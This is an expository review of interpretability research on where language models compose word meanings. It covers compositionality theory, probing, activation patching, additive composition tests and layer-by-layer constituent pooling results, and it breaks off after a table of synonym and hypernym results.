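# Where language models combine word meanings: distributed and localised composition across layers, and causal tracing of compositional roles

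## What composition is, and what it means to locate it in a model

Semantic composition means building the meaning of a larger expression from the meanings of its parts and the way they are joined. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has to derive the meanings of phrases and sentences from them. Interpretability researchers want to know whether models do this in one layer or across many, and which components they use.

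Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas published two papers in 2026 whose results seem to conflict. In March, *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* reported that composition is "distributed across network depth". In July, *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* traced the handling of who did what to whom to "highly localised circuits", with 89–92% of the measured influence falling within 28 components. Both findings may be right, but that depends first on what "composition" and "localised" mean, and then on what each experiment measured.

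### The principle of compositionality

On the traditional view, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together fix what the expression means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), in its revision of November 2025, gives a formal version that goes back to the logician Richard Montague:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here e₁ to eₖ are expressions, and F is a grammatical rule that joins them into a larger one. The function m assigns each expression its meaning, and G is an operation on meanings that corresponds to F. The meanings of the parts and the rule that joined them therefore determine the meaning of the whole.

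The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates composition with the sentence "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine into one meaning, α, and those of "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into another, β. α and β then combine into the meaning of the sentence. This is why a person who knows the word "puppy" can understand "the puppy sleeps quietly" on first hearing it.

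The idiom "pull strings" does not work this way, since the ordinary meanings of "pull" and "strings" don't yield "use one's influence to get ahead". But people also say "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies the figurative meaning in a fairly regular way, so the idiom seems to have some meaningful parts.

The meaning of a phrase depends on how its words are arranged as well as on the words themselves. A crude way to get a vector for a phrase is to average its word vectors, but Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that this loses the compositional structure. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same average.

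G is also not one simple operation, even for an adjective followed by a noun. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) bases its tests on differences in what combinations of words imply. A red car is a car, a vehicle and a red vehicle. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but not a small animal. "Trenchcoat" and "turncoat" both end in "coat", but only the first names a kind of coat.

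The principle alone rules out little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1994 formal result by Wlodek Zadrozny that any assignment of meanings can be rewritten as a compositional one if meanings are allowed to be abstract enough. Asking whether a language model "is compositional" in that sense is therefore not very informative. The same encyclopedia takes a more useful distinction from the philosopher Ryan Nefdt. A system has outcome compositionality if its inputs and outputs look as though it combined meanings, and process compositionality if it actually carries out the combining steps. Someone who has memorised "better late than never" as a block gets the outcome without the process. The experiments on where composition happens all study the process, since they are designed to find the model's version of G and the layers and parts that carry it out.

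### Tokens, constituents and the parts of a transformer

A model starts from tokens, but the principle of compositionality applies to constituents. A tokeniser, which splits text into tokens for the model, may cut "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al", none of which means anything relevant. A constituent is a group of tokens that forms one linguistic unit, such as a word or a phrase. Adjacent words don't always form a constituent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia shows with the string "the book fell". In "the boy believed the book fell", the string is a constituent, and a speaker can move it to the front, as in "the book fell, the boy believed". In "the boy who put the note in the book fell", the same words are adjacent, but the boy is what fell, and moving them to the front produces nonsense. A model that only joined neighbouring tokens would misinterpret the second sentence.

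Almost all current language models are transformers, and they share a basic plan. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which runs through all the layers from bottom to top. Researchers call it the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. For position i and layer ℓ:

vector after layer ℓ = vector before layer ℓ + outputs of the attention heads at i + output of the MLP at i

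Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token can read part of the vector at another token and add it to the residual stream at its own position. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately, computing a nonlinear function of the vector there and adding the result to the stream. From here on, "component" means one attention head or one MLP in one layer.

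This architecture limits how composition can happen. The words of a phrase start out at different positions, so at least one attention head has to help join them. An MLP may then turn the pair into something that neither word contributed alone, which "small elephant" seems to require. In models that predict text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "red" in "red car" therefore cannot include information from "car", and the meaning of the phrase can form only at "car" or a later token. Because layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it wholesale, the words' separate meanings can also survive alongside the combined one for many layers, which makes it harder to say when composition is finished.

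Sentences need more than joined phrases. They need an account of who takes which part in the event. Linguists call these parts semantic roles, and in the preprint of the July paper Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) illustrate them with this sentence:

"The courier delivered the package to the office with the truck."

The courier is the agent, the one who acts. The package is the theme, the thing transferred. The office is the goal, and the truck is the instrument. The word that occupies a role is its filler, so "truck" is the filler of the instrument role. Grammar gives only partial clues to the roles. "With the truck" names an instrument, but "with Mary" would name a companion. "Give the book to Mary" and "give Mary the book" assign the same roles in a different order. To assign roles, a model has to combine the verb, the preposition and the noun, which are at different positions in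 the sentence.

### Four senses of "localised"

Researchers use "localised" in at least four senses, and they do not always say which one they intend.

A computation is localised in depth if it happens within one layer or a narrow band of layers. Depth is position in the stack, often given as a percentage of all layers to compare, for example, 16-layer and 36-layer models. A computation is localised in components if a few heads and MLPs perform it, whichever layers they are in. It is localised in token positions if the relevant information is in the representations of a few tokens, such as the last token of a phrase, rather than of every token in the sentence.

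The vector at each position of Pythia-1B, a small open model, has 2,048 entries, and a feature such as "this noun is an instrument" need not be localised in any one of them. It may instead be localised in a direction of the vector space, which is a fixed set of 2,048 weights such that the weighted sum of the entries measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, in a toy vector with two entries, a feature might have the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature is then spread over both entries, but a single quantity, 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second, captures it completely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat this as the typical situation in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical account of how to match simple algorithms to the internals of a network. They take the features of interest to be linear subspaces (single directions, or small bundles of them) that draw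 on overlapping sets of neural activations.

Being localised in one sense implies very little about the others. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Suppose that exactly one head in every layer helps compose a certain phrase, and no other component does. Only 16 components (11%) would be involved, but they would span the full depth of the network. If instead all nine components of layer 5 shared the task and no others contributed, composition would be confined to one layer but spread across every component in it.

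*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025), a study of how the model Gemma 2-2B processes phrases like "piece of cake", reports that most of the computation happens in early layers, which is localisation in depth, and at the final tokens of the phrase, which is localisation in position. Certain attention heads recur across several idioms, so there is also some localisation in components. But the study found no universal idiom direction, and the heads matched each idiom through its own representation. Whether idiom processing counts as "localised" therefore depends on whether the question is about depth, position, components or representations.

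A cleaner example comes from a model trained only on composition. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer GPT-2 from scratch on an artificial task with three input tokens. The correct output was f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ were random lookup tables, so a model that worked stepwise would first have to find the intermediate result, f₁(x₁, x₂). At every layer and position, the researchers compared the internal vectors of inputs that share this result with those of inputs that do not. When the model generalised well, inputs with the same intermediate result formed tight clusters at particular layers and positions. The clusters are clear at layer 3 at the second token, the first position where both arguments of f₁ are available.

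But when Chang and colleagues let one input variable affect the output along two separate paths, the model formed different representations of the intermediate result for different contexts, instead of the single one it had formed before. The same architecture can therefore produce a well-localised intermediate step or a scattered one, depending on the task, so a finding about one kind of composition may not apply to another.

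The March 2026 paper uses "distributed" to describe how composition is spread across layers, while the July 2026 paper uses "localised" to mean that a few heads and MLPs carry most of the measured influence. The two claims are compatible. Each layer of Pythia-1B, the model behind the main role results, has only nine components, so a circuit of 28 must span several layers. The papers may still not describe the same process, because they use different tasks and intervene on the model in different ways.

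### Reading information out and testing whether the model uses it

The oldest tool for this kind of search is the linear probe. A researcher records the model's internal vectors at some layer for many inputs, then trains a linear classifier on those vectors to predict a property of each input, such as whether a noun is an instrument. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the property can be computed from that layer's vectors with a weighted sum.

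A vector can encode a property that the model does not use. The vector at each position encodes many properties, and the researcher trains the probe, which is not part of the model, to find one of them. Later layers may have no component that takes input from the direction the probe finds, in which case the feature is a by-product and erasing it would not change the output. The model may instead rely on something that is only correlated with the property.

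Dhar and colleagues found that probing results can differ from a model's behaviour. They trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the internal vectors from every fifth layer of several models to predict whether one adjective-noun expression follows from another. The probes did better than chance across models and layers, usually best in the middle layers. Their results changed little between versions of a model, but the models' answers to questions did change. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had an F1 score of 78 out of 100, and its instruction-tuned version scored 18. Some of that gap may come from the way instruction-tuned models respond to prompts, but nothing in the probing results predicted it. The researchers state in their limitations that probing reveals whether information is present but cannot settle whether the model uses it, and they recommend causal interventions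 to test that.

Ablation is the simplest such intervention. The researcher runs the model once as normal and once with one component switched off, for example by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and compares the model's outputs. If the behaviour gets worse, the component mattered for it.

Removing part of a network puts it in a state that never occurred in training, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) guards against this. It removes attention heads one at a time at the tokens of an idiom, looking for heads whose removal lowers the probability of the figurative reading and raises that of the literal one. It then keeps 20 of the heads that rank high on both criteria. General damage is unlikely to make the literal reading more probable, so using both criteria makes it more plausible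 that these heads retrieve the figurative meaning.

Activation patching avoids much of the problem by replacing a component's output with a natural value, taken from the same model's run on another input. The courier sentence illustrates the steps, with invented probabilities. The clean prompt is "The courier delivered the package to the", where the expected next word is "office". The corrupted prompt is "The courier delivered the package with the", where "truck" is more likely. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

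1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component at every position. The probability of "office" is 0.60.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The probability of "office" falls to 0.10.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen component and position put in the stored output from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes with the new value. The probability of "office" is now 0.45.
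4. Work out how much of the lost ground the patch recovered:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here, patching one component's output restored 70% of the difference between the prompts. The researcher repeats the third step for other components, layers and positions to build a map.

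It is easy to read too much into such maps, for two reasons. First, the effects do not have to add up to 1. If one head passes its result to a second head in a later layer, patching either may recover 0.70, because both lie on the same path. Second, patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. The courier, the verb and the package are the same in both, so the map does not show any processing of them that the two prompts share. A researcher who varies only the preposition will find the components that respond to the preposition, and these may be few even if composing the whole sentence involves many.

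Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. "Causal tracing" and "activation patching" now often mean the same thing, and Geiger and colleagues group both with ablation in one family of interventions. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues argued that adjusting weights outside the places that tracing picked out can also change a stored fact. Finding a place that information passes through is evidence about how the model computes, but it does not show that this is the only place that matters.

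Researchers assemble circuits from such maps. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a circuit as a subnetwork responsible for a specific task ability. The standard way to check a circuit is to measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is active. The formula has the same form as the one for the patching effect. If the full model scores 0.90, a model with every connection disabled scores 0.10, and the circuit alone scores 0.74, the faithfulness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

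### What each hypothesis predicts about damage at different depths

Patching maps the components involved. A more direct way to test at what depth composition happens is to disturb a constituent's tokens at one layer, run the rest of the model, measure how much accuracy falls, and repeat this at every other layer. Constituent-aware pooling, the method of the March 2026 paper, does this by merging a constituent's token vectors into one.

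The test is based on the idea that a model needs the separate parts of a phrase only until it has combined them. Disturbing the parts before then destroys information that later layers have yet to use, while disturbing them afterwards should do little damage because the combined meaning is already in place. If a single layer does the composing, damage should stay high up to that layer and then drop abruptly. If composition is gradual, damage should decline steadily, because each layer completes a share of the work and leaves less to destroy.

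The figures below are invented for illustration. They show the accuracy lost, in percentage points, in an imaginary 12-layer model. In the middle column, layer 5 does all the composing, and in the right-hand column, composition is spread evenly across the layers.

| Disturbance before layer | Composition in layer 5 only | Gradual composition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 |
| 6 | 5 | 26 |
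| 8 | 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 |

The first hypothesis gives a step and the second a slope. The remaining 5 points represent harm from the disturbance that is unrelated to composition, such as disrupting the model's information about word order. Real experiments need control conditions to estimate this harm, since it may well vary with depth and could then produce a slope on its own.

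A step in the curve would be fairly strong evidence that composition happens in one place. A slope is weaker evidence for gradual composition than it looks, because published curves average thousands of examples. If the model composes "red car" in layer 3, "small elephant" in layer 6 and a longer phrase in layer 9, each example has a sharp step, but the average is still a slope. Telling the two cases apart would require curves for single phrases, or at least for groups of phrases of the same kind.

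## Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts

Before researchers intervened on models to study composition, they looked for signs of it in the models' vectors. If a model composes meanings, its vector for "green eggs and ham" should depend systematically on its vectors for "green eggs" and "and ham". A researcher can test this by collecting vectors for many phrases and their parts, fitting a function that predicts each phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts, and checking how well it works on new phrases.

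Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, called the distance between the predicted and actual vectors tree reconstruction error. The tree is the syntax tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and then into smaller phrases. A phrase is the parent of the parts directly below it, which are its children. Andreas warned that learning the composition function from data can give a trivial solution. A flexible enough function will fit almost any set of vectors, so most studies use simple functions.

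### Additive and affine composition

The simplest composition function is addition. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, trace the idea to the 14th-century philosopher John Buridan, who held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Like averaging, addition gives the same result for any word order.

An affine map is slightly richer. It gives the left child a and the right child b different weights and adds a constant vector β:

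prediction = α₁a + α₂b + β

The weights and β are the same for every phrase. To take an invented example, suppose a model's vectors have only two entries, with (2, 1) for "red", (1, 3) for "car" and (5, 12) for "red car". Addition predicts (3, 4). If fitting on other phrases gave α₁ = 1, α₂ = 2 and β = (0, 1), the affine prediction is:

1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) + (0, 1) = (4, 8)

The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, sum the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

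addition: (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 63 / 65 ≈ 0.969

affine map: (4 × 5 + 8 × 12) / (8.94 × 13) ≈ 0.998

The unequal weights also make the affine map sensitive to order. For "car red" it predicts (5, 6), while addition still predicts (3, 4). But neither function has a term in which the two parts interact, so "small" contributes the same vector to "small elephant" as to "small car".

### An early test on 823,000 phrases

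Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested such functions on 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts with annotated syntax trees. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are now mainly of historical interest. They represented each phrase by either the vector at a single token or the average of the vectors at all its tokens. All vectors came from the last layer, so the results don't show how composition differs between layers.

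They compared six ways of predicting the parent: the sum of the children, the left child alone, the right child alone, a weighted sum, an affine map and a small neural network. The affine map did best in most cases. For BERT's averaged vectors, its mean cosine similarity was 0.907, compared with 0.890 for the neural network and 0.821 for addition.

These scores overstate how good the predictions are, because the vectors of such models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated phrases have similar vectors. With RoBERTa's single-token vectors, using the left child as the prediction scored 0.9985. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing the prediction's distance from the true phrase by its distance from a random one, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. On this measure, with BERT's averaged vectors, addition scored 0.387, the affine map 0.210, and the right child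 alone 0.217.

That last number is hard to read as evidence of composition, since a function that ignores one of the parts isn't composing anything. Grammar may partly explain it, because the trees in this dataset branch to the right and the right child often holds most of the words, as in "in" plus "american romance". Averaging probably contributes too. If context had no effect on token vectors, a phrase's average would be almost exactly a weighted average of its children's averages, whether or not the model had composed anything. The affine map had a clearer lead in GPT-2, at 0.348 against 0.423 for the right child. Still, the results fit an earlier finding in Yu and Ettinger's *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020) that phrase vectors rely heavily on word content, with little evidence of subtler composition.

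Liu and Neubig also tested whether the phrases that were hard to predict were the ones people consider non-compositional. They matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town", and three annotators rated the compositionality of about 1,000 phrases. The ratings correlated poorly with prediction accuracy. The best rank correlation was 0.19, for RoBERTa, and five of the eight combinations of model and vector type had correlations close to zero. The best accuracy at picking the idiom out of a pair was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

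Liu and Neubig took this as a sign that the models may not properly distinguish idioms from literal phrases. The result could also reflect a flaw in the measure. *Anatomy of an Idiom* found attention heads that recur across idioms in Gemma 2-2B, so at least one newer model has some mechanism for processing them, which prediction error at the last layer might well miss.

Newer embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, do somewhat better. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". Addition reached an average cosine similarity of 0.772, and the best method, a form of linear regression, reached 0.868. The additive scores correlated at 0.22 to 0.28 with human ratings of how predictable a compound's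 meaning is, compared with −0.11 for BERT.

Addition worked equally well for invented compounds like "zoodough", and Nagar and colleagues conclude from this that compositionality comes from the architecture rather than the training. That doesn't follow, because a model can learn a general pattern from its training data and apply it to new words. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence against their conclusion. The researchers predicted sentence vectors by adding up vectors for the concepts in each sentence, such as "location" and "genre". In an untrained BERT, the predicted and actual vectors had a similarity of 0.9884, and shuffling which concepts went with which sentence only lowered it to 0.9882. After 20,000 training steps, the similarity was 0.879 with the right concepts and 0.772 with shuffled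 ones. Training had lowered the overall similarity but made it depend more on having the right concepts.

### From word pieces to words

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, asked the same question about fragments of words. They chose 3,432 words that six models can read either as one token or as two, such as "limit", which can also be split into "li" and "mit". They fed the word and its two pieces to the model separately, recorded the vectors at each layer, and added the pieces' vectors.

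The sums may form the same pattern as the whole-word vectors but be turned in a different direction. Peng and colleagues therefore used 2,745 of the words to find the single rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best lined up the two sets. They applied it to the other 687 and counted how often the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in every model and at every layer, but the models fell into three groups:

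| Models | Match between summed pieces and whole words |
|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | High, and maintained into the late layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good in early layers, falling in later ones |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate at the embedding layer, then lost almost at once |

The groups were the same in versions without instruction tuning, so the differences must arise in pretraining. Peng and colleagues suspect that they come from the mix of training data, which developers mostly do not disclose. In all the models, words with internal structure, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", matched better than root words like "dog".

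In this set-up, the researchers ran each word piece through the model separately and added the vectors themselves, while the whole word was a single token. No model had to join the pieces, so the results don't show that Llama can't. When the researchers ran both pieces through together before adding their vectors, the match improved in every model, and Llama's became high in the middle layers. Attention could then have carried information from the first piece to the second, so the sum may have included some of the model's own composition. Causal experiments on word pieces are needed to find out which layers do this.

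Peng and colleagues also tested what information the summed vectors retain. A linear classifier could tell root words from non-root words with an F1 score above 80 at all depths, compared with about 56 for random guessing. This held even for Llama at layers where the sums no longer matched the whole words. Regression could recover word length best in the early layers, less well in the middle, and somewhat better again at the end, and the models fell into the same three groups. A vector can thus keep information about a word's make-up after it stops resembling the sum of its parts.

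### Adjectives and nouns: encoding against performance

In the 2026 study by Dhar and colleagues, probing results held steady while the models' answers changed. The study covered four model families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version. One test concerned whether an inference still holds when an adjective is added. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. A second test used inferences of the "small elephant" kind, and a third used 45 sets of words of the "turncoat" kind.

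Larger models often did worse. On the first test, Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 score was 78 with 7 billion parameters and 13 with 14 billion. On the third, Gemma 2's score was 77% with 2 billion parameters and 45% with 9 billion. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently use it.

The task scores may be unreliable, however. On the second test, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the weighted F1 score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced two-way test. On the first test, three models from different families all scored exactly 78.49, which also looks like the result of a constant answer. Some of the high scores may therefore come from models repeating an answer that happened to be right most of the time, and some of the falls from models switching to a different default answer. The classifiers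 might also do well by recognising adjectives like "alleged", without any information about how they combine with the noun.

### Local and global composition

Liu and Neubig tested local compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia defines as the meaning of an expression depending only on the meanings of its immediate constituents and the rule that joined them. Under global compositionality, the meaning may also depend on the constituents of those constituents, and on how they were joined. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) had separated compositionality into five testable properties. One of these, localism, is the counterpart for models and concerns whether a model works out smaller constituents before larger ones.

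Suppose "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean exactly the same thing. Local compositionality then requires "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" to mean the same thing, while global compositionality allows their meanings to differ, because only the first contains the word "book".

Dhar and colleagues left localism out of their tests for this reason. In the general formula, the meaning of the whole is a function of the parts, but there is no limit on how far down the tree those parts can be. A transformer is well suited to using parts from further down, since its attention heads can still read the vector at "book" after a later position has built a vector for "book thieves". If a model gives the two noun phrases identical vectors but the two sentences different ones, a local predictor receives the same inputs both times and must get at least one sentence wrong, even though the model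 may have built both from their parts by a regular procedure. Failing an affine test shows even less, because the model's function could be local but not affine.

Pagin and Westerståhl describe a series of weaker versions of the requirement, the last of which says only that the individual words and the complete structure must together determine the meaning. But a speaker relying on that version alone would need to learn the effect of infinitely many complex structures one by one. In *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) see the same tension in neural networks. Local composition seems necessary for reliable generalisation, but natural language is not always composed locally, so they ask how local a model's composition should be.

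### Prediction at different depths

Guo and colleagues repeated the prediction at every layer of SBERT, a small six-layer model for sentence vectors, which might seem to show where composition happens. They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity to the correct vector and by how often the correct vector was among the five nearest to the prediction. The gap in the fourth column is the difference between the second and third columns.

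| Layer | Similarity, correct concepts | Similarity, shuffled concepts | Gap | Correct vector in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.082 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 59% |

Which layer looks most compositional depends on the choice of score. Guo and colleagues report that additive composition peaks at layer 4 or 5 and drops at the last layer, which holds for raw similarity, but the gap over the shuffled baseline is by far the largest at the last layer.

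The result at layer 0 is even more troubling, because the correct vector is among the nearest five as often there as at the final layer, although layer 0 is the model's input, before any attention head has acted. The researchers represent a sentence by averaging its token vectors, and an average of word vectors is additive by construction, so the averaging alone could explain the result. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures a similar prediction error layer by layer for commands with modifiers such as "twice". It also averages token vectors to represent the combination, so the same doubt applies to its results.

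Even without averaging, a good fit at layer 10 would not show that layer 10 composed the phrase. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so the composition could have happened at layer 3. The parts also might not have fully combined, since an additive prediction would fit very well if the stream simply held both word vectors and a later MLP computed their interaction. And as with any probe, later layers may not use the information the fit detects. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the vectors and measure the effect on the output, for example by merging a constituent's tokens partway through the network or by swapping the vectors for roles and their fillers.

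## Merging the tokens of a constituent at each layer

The evidence for distributed composition in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* comes from constituent-aware pooling. Aljaafari and colleagues merge the tokens of each word or phrase at one layer, count how many answers change, and repeat this at other layers. Merging should change few answers once a model has combined the parts.

### How the method works

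The model runs normally up to the chosen layer. A procedure outside the model then groups the tokens. For word-level pooling, it reverses the tokenisation to find which tokens make up each word. For phrase-level pooling, a parser (a program that analyses the grammatical structure of a sentence) supplies the groups. A single vector replaces the vectors in each group, and the remaining layers run on the shorter sequence.

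A group that runs from token sᵢ to token eᵢ shrinks to one token, so the sequence loses eᵢ − sᵢ tokens. A sequence of K tokens therefore ends up with length:

G = K − Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ)

Suppose a tokeniser splits "mammal that barks" into "m", "amm", "al", "that", "bark" and "s". The words cover tokens 1 to 3, token 4, and tokens 5 to 6, so G = 6 − (2 + 0 + 1) = 3.

Aljaafari and colleagues compare four ways to produce the new vector. For illustration, the pieces of "mammal" could have the two-entry vectors (3, 0) for "m", (0, 2) for "amm" and (0, 4) for "al".

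| Pooling function | Operation | Vector for "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the vectors | (3, 6) |
| Mean | Divide the sum by the number of tokens | (1, 2) |
| Maximum | Take the largest value of each entry | (3, 4) |
| Last token | Keep the vector at "al" | (0, 4) |

The sum and the mean point in the same direction and differ only in length. Transformers of this kind rescale vectors before each attention or MLP block, so the two should do similar damage. The maximum mixes entries from different tokens, which could disrupt any feature that is spread over many entries. Last-token pooling discards the vectors at "m" and "amm", but in a left-to-right model only the "al" position can have received information from the whole word. If a model gathers the word's meaning there, last-token pooling should be harmless in later layers.

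Merging also shortens the sequence, which brings the words closer together. This matters in Llama, Gemma and Qwen because every attention layer uses the distance between positions. GPT-2 adds position information once, at the input, so its vectors keep traces of their old positions. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that this may contribute to the damage.

### Tasks, models and test items

The three tasks come from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and each has a one-token answer. In the definition task, the prompt is a definition followed by "is called a", and the model must supply the term. In the other two, the prompt is a word followed by "is a synonym of" or "is a type of". For "cat is a type of", the answer is "animal", which linguists call a hypernym of "cat".

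Aljaafari and colleagues report results for eight models, the number given in the abstract: GPT-2 small and large, the first-generation Gemma-2B, Llama3-3B and 8B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. The description of the experiments also lists GPT-2 medium, but the paper gives no results for it. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning it on the tasks. The results below are for the original models unless stated otherwise.

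They tested pooling only on items the model had answered correctly without it. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and a drop of 25 points means a quarter of the correct answers became wrong. This keeps ordinary errors out of the results, but it leaves some very small samples. GPT-2 small got 2.59% of the synonyms right, so its synonym results are based on about 200 words. Llama3-8B got 25.17% of the definitions right and GPT-2 small 7.10%, so the test items also differ between models.

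The scoring is strict. In one example, pooling changed Gemma's hypernym for "voice" from "sound" to "noise", and this counts as a complete failure.

### Word-level results on definitions

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on the definition task when the tokens were merged at 1%, 25%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth.

| Model | Pooling | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
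|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Mean | 9.15 | 4.94 | 2.62 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 large | Maximum | 8.06 | 5.19 | 5.28 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 large | Last token | 23.10 | 19.43 | 6.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mean | 12.27 | 8.59 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maximum | 12.63 | 18.61 | 7.23 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Last token | 14.94 | 17.89 | 5.30 | 0.54 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean | 24.99 | 5.87 | 3.40 | 1.77 |
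| Llama3-8B | Maximum | 25.49 | 20.02 | 7.31 | 2.80 |
| Llama3-8B | Last token | 99.97 | 94.57 | 60.40 | 8.41 |
| Gemma-2B | Mean | 23.51 | 16.20 | 31.03 | 10.61 |
| Gemma-2B | Maximum | 97.91 | 86.32 | 52.38 | 6.87 |
| Gemma-2B | Last token | 98.46 | 88.50 | 62.65 | 8.27 |

Sum pooling usually gave almost the same results as mean pooling, as one would expect because the sum is a rescaled mean. With sum pooling, the drops for Llama3-8B were 24.94, 5.74, 3.54 and 1.77 points.

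Under mean pooling, the damage falls with depth in three of the four models. In the fourth, Gemma-2B, it is almost twice as large at 75% depth as at 25%. This increase fits neither composition at a single layer nor a steady build-up across layers.

These averages probably understate the effect on the words that the method merges, because word-level pooling leaves a definition unchanged if every word in it is already a single token. On average, pooling shortened the definition prompts by only 3% for GPT-2 and Qwen, and by 9–10% for Gemma and Llama. In a 15-token prompt, 3% is less than half a token, so roughly half or more of the GPT-2 and Qwen prompts had nothing to merge.

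### The collapse under last-token pooling

At 1% depth, Llama3-8B lost a quarter of its correct answers under mean pooling and practically all of them under last-token pooling. Aljaafari and colleagues think this challenges the common assumption that a unit's last token summarises it. On the definition task, last-token pooling caused early drops of more than 90% only in Gemma and the two Llamas, although they report such drops across models. The GPT-2 and Qwen models lost between 15 and 23 points. They suggest that Qwen withstands pooling better than Llama and Gemma because of its byte-level tokeniser and multilingual training. But that would apply to every pooling function, so it does not explain why Llama3-8B lost four times as much under last-token pooling as under mean pooling.

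The loss of word pieces can hardly explain the whole drop of 99.97 points. A drop that large means that pooling changed nearly every prompt, including definitions made of common words that Llama's large vocabulary should keep whole, so the method must have merged something besides split words.

One candidate is the start-of-text token, which Llama's and Gemma's tokenisers normally put in front of every prompt, while GPT-2's and Qwen's normally do not. Attention heads in many language models direct much of their attention to the first position, and the model can break down without it. If the grouping procedure attached the start token to the first word, last-token pooling would have deleted the start token from every prompt.

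This is a conjecture, but it fits the data on prompt length. Llama and Qwen have vocabularies of similar size, yet pooling shortened Llama's definition prompts by 10% and Qwen's by 3%. One extra merged token in a 14-token prompt would account for the difference. Repeating the experiment with the first position left out of every group would show whether the conjecture is correct. Until then, the collapse is poor evidence about how Llama or Gemma composes words.

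### Synonyms and hypernyms

Pooling did far more damage on the other two tasks, even with the mean:

| Model | Task | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Synonym | 98.49 | 97.63 | 27.59 | 1.51 |
| GPT-2 large | Hypernym | 99.32 | 98.75 | 29.85 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Synonym | 81.53 | 89.91 | 69.60 | 3.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hypernym | 82.41 | 96.32 | 71.45 | 1.89 |
| Llama3-8B | Synonym | 99.90 | 83.50 | 50.55 | 9.96 |
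| Llama3-8B | Hypernym | 99.99 | 76.97 | 24.39 | 4.49 |
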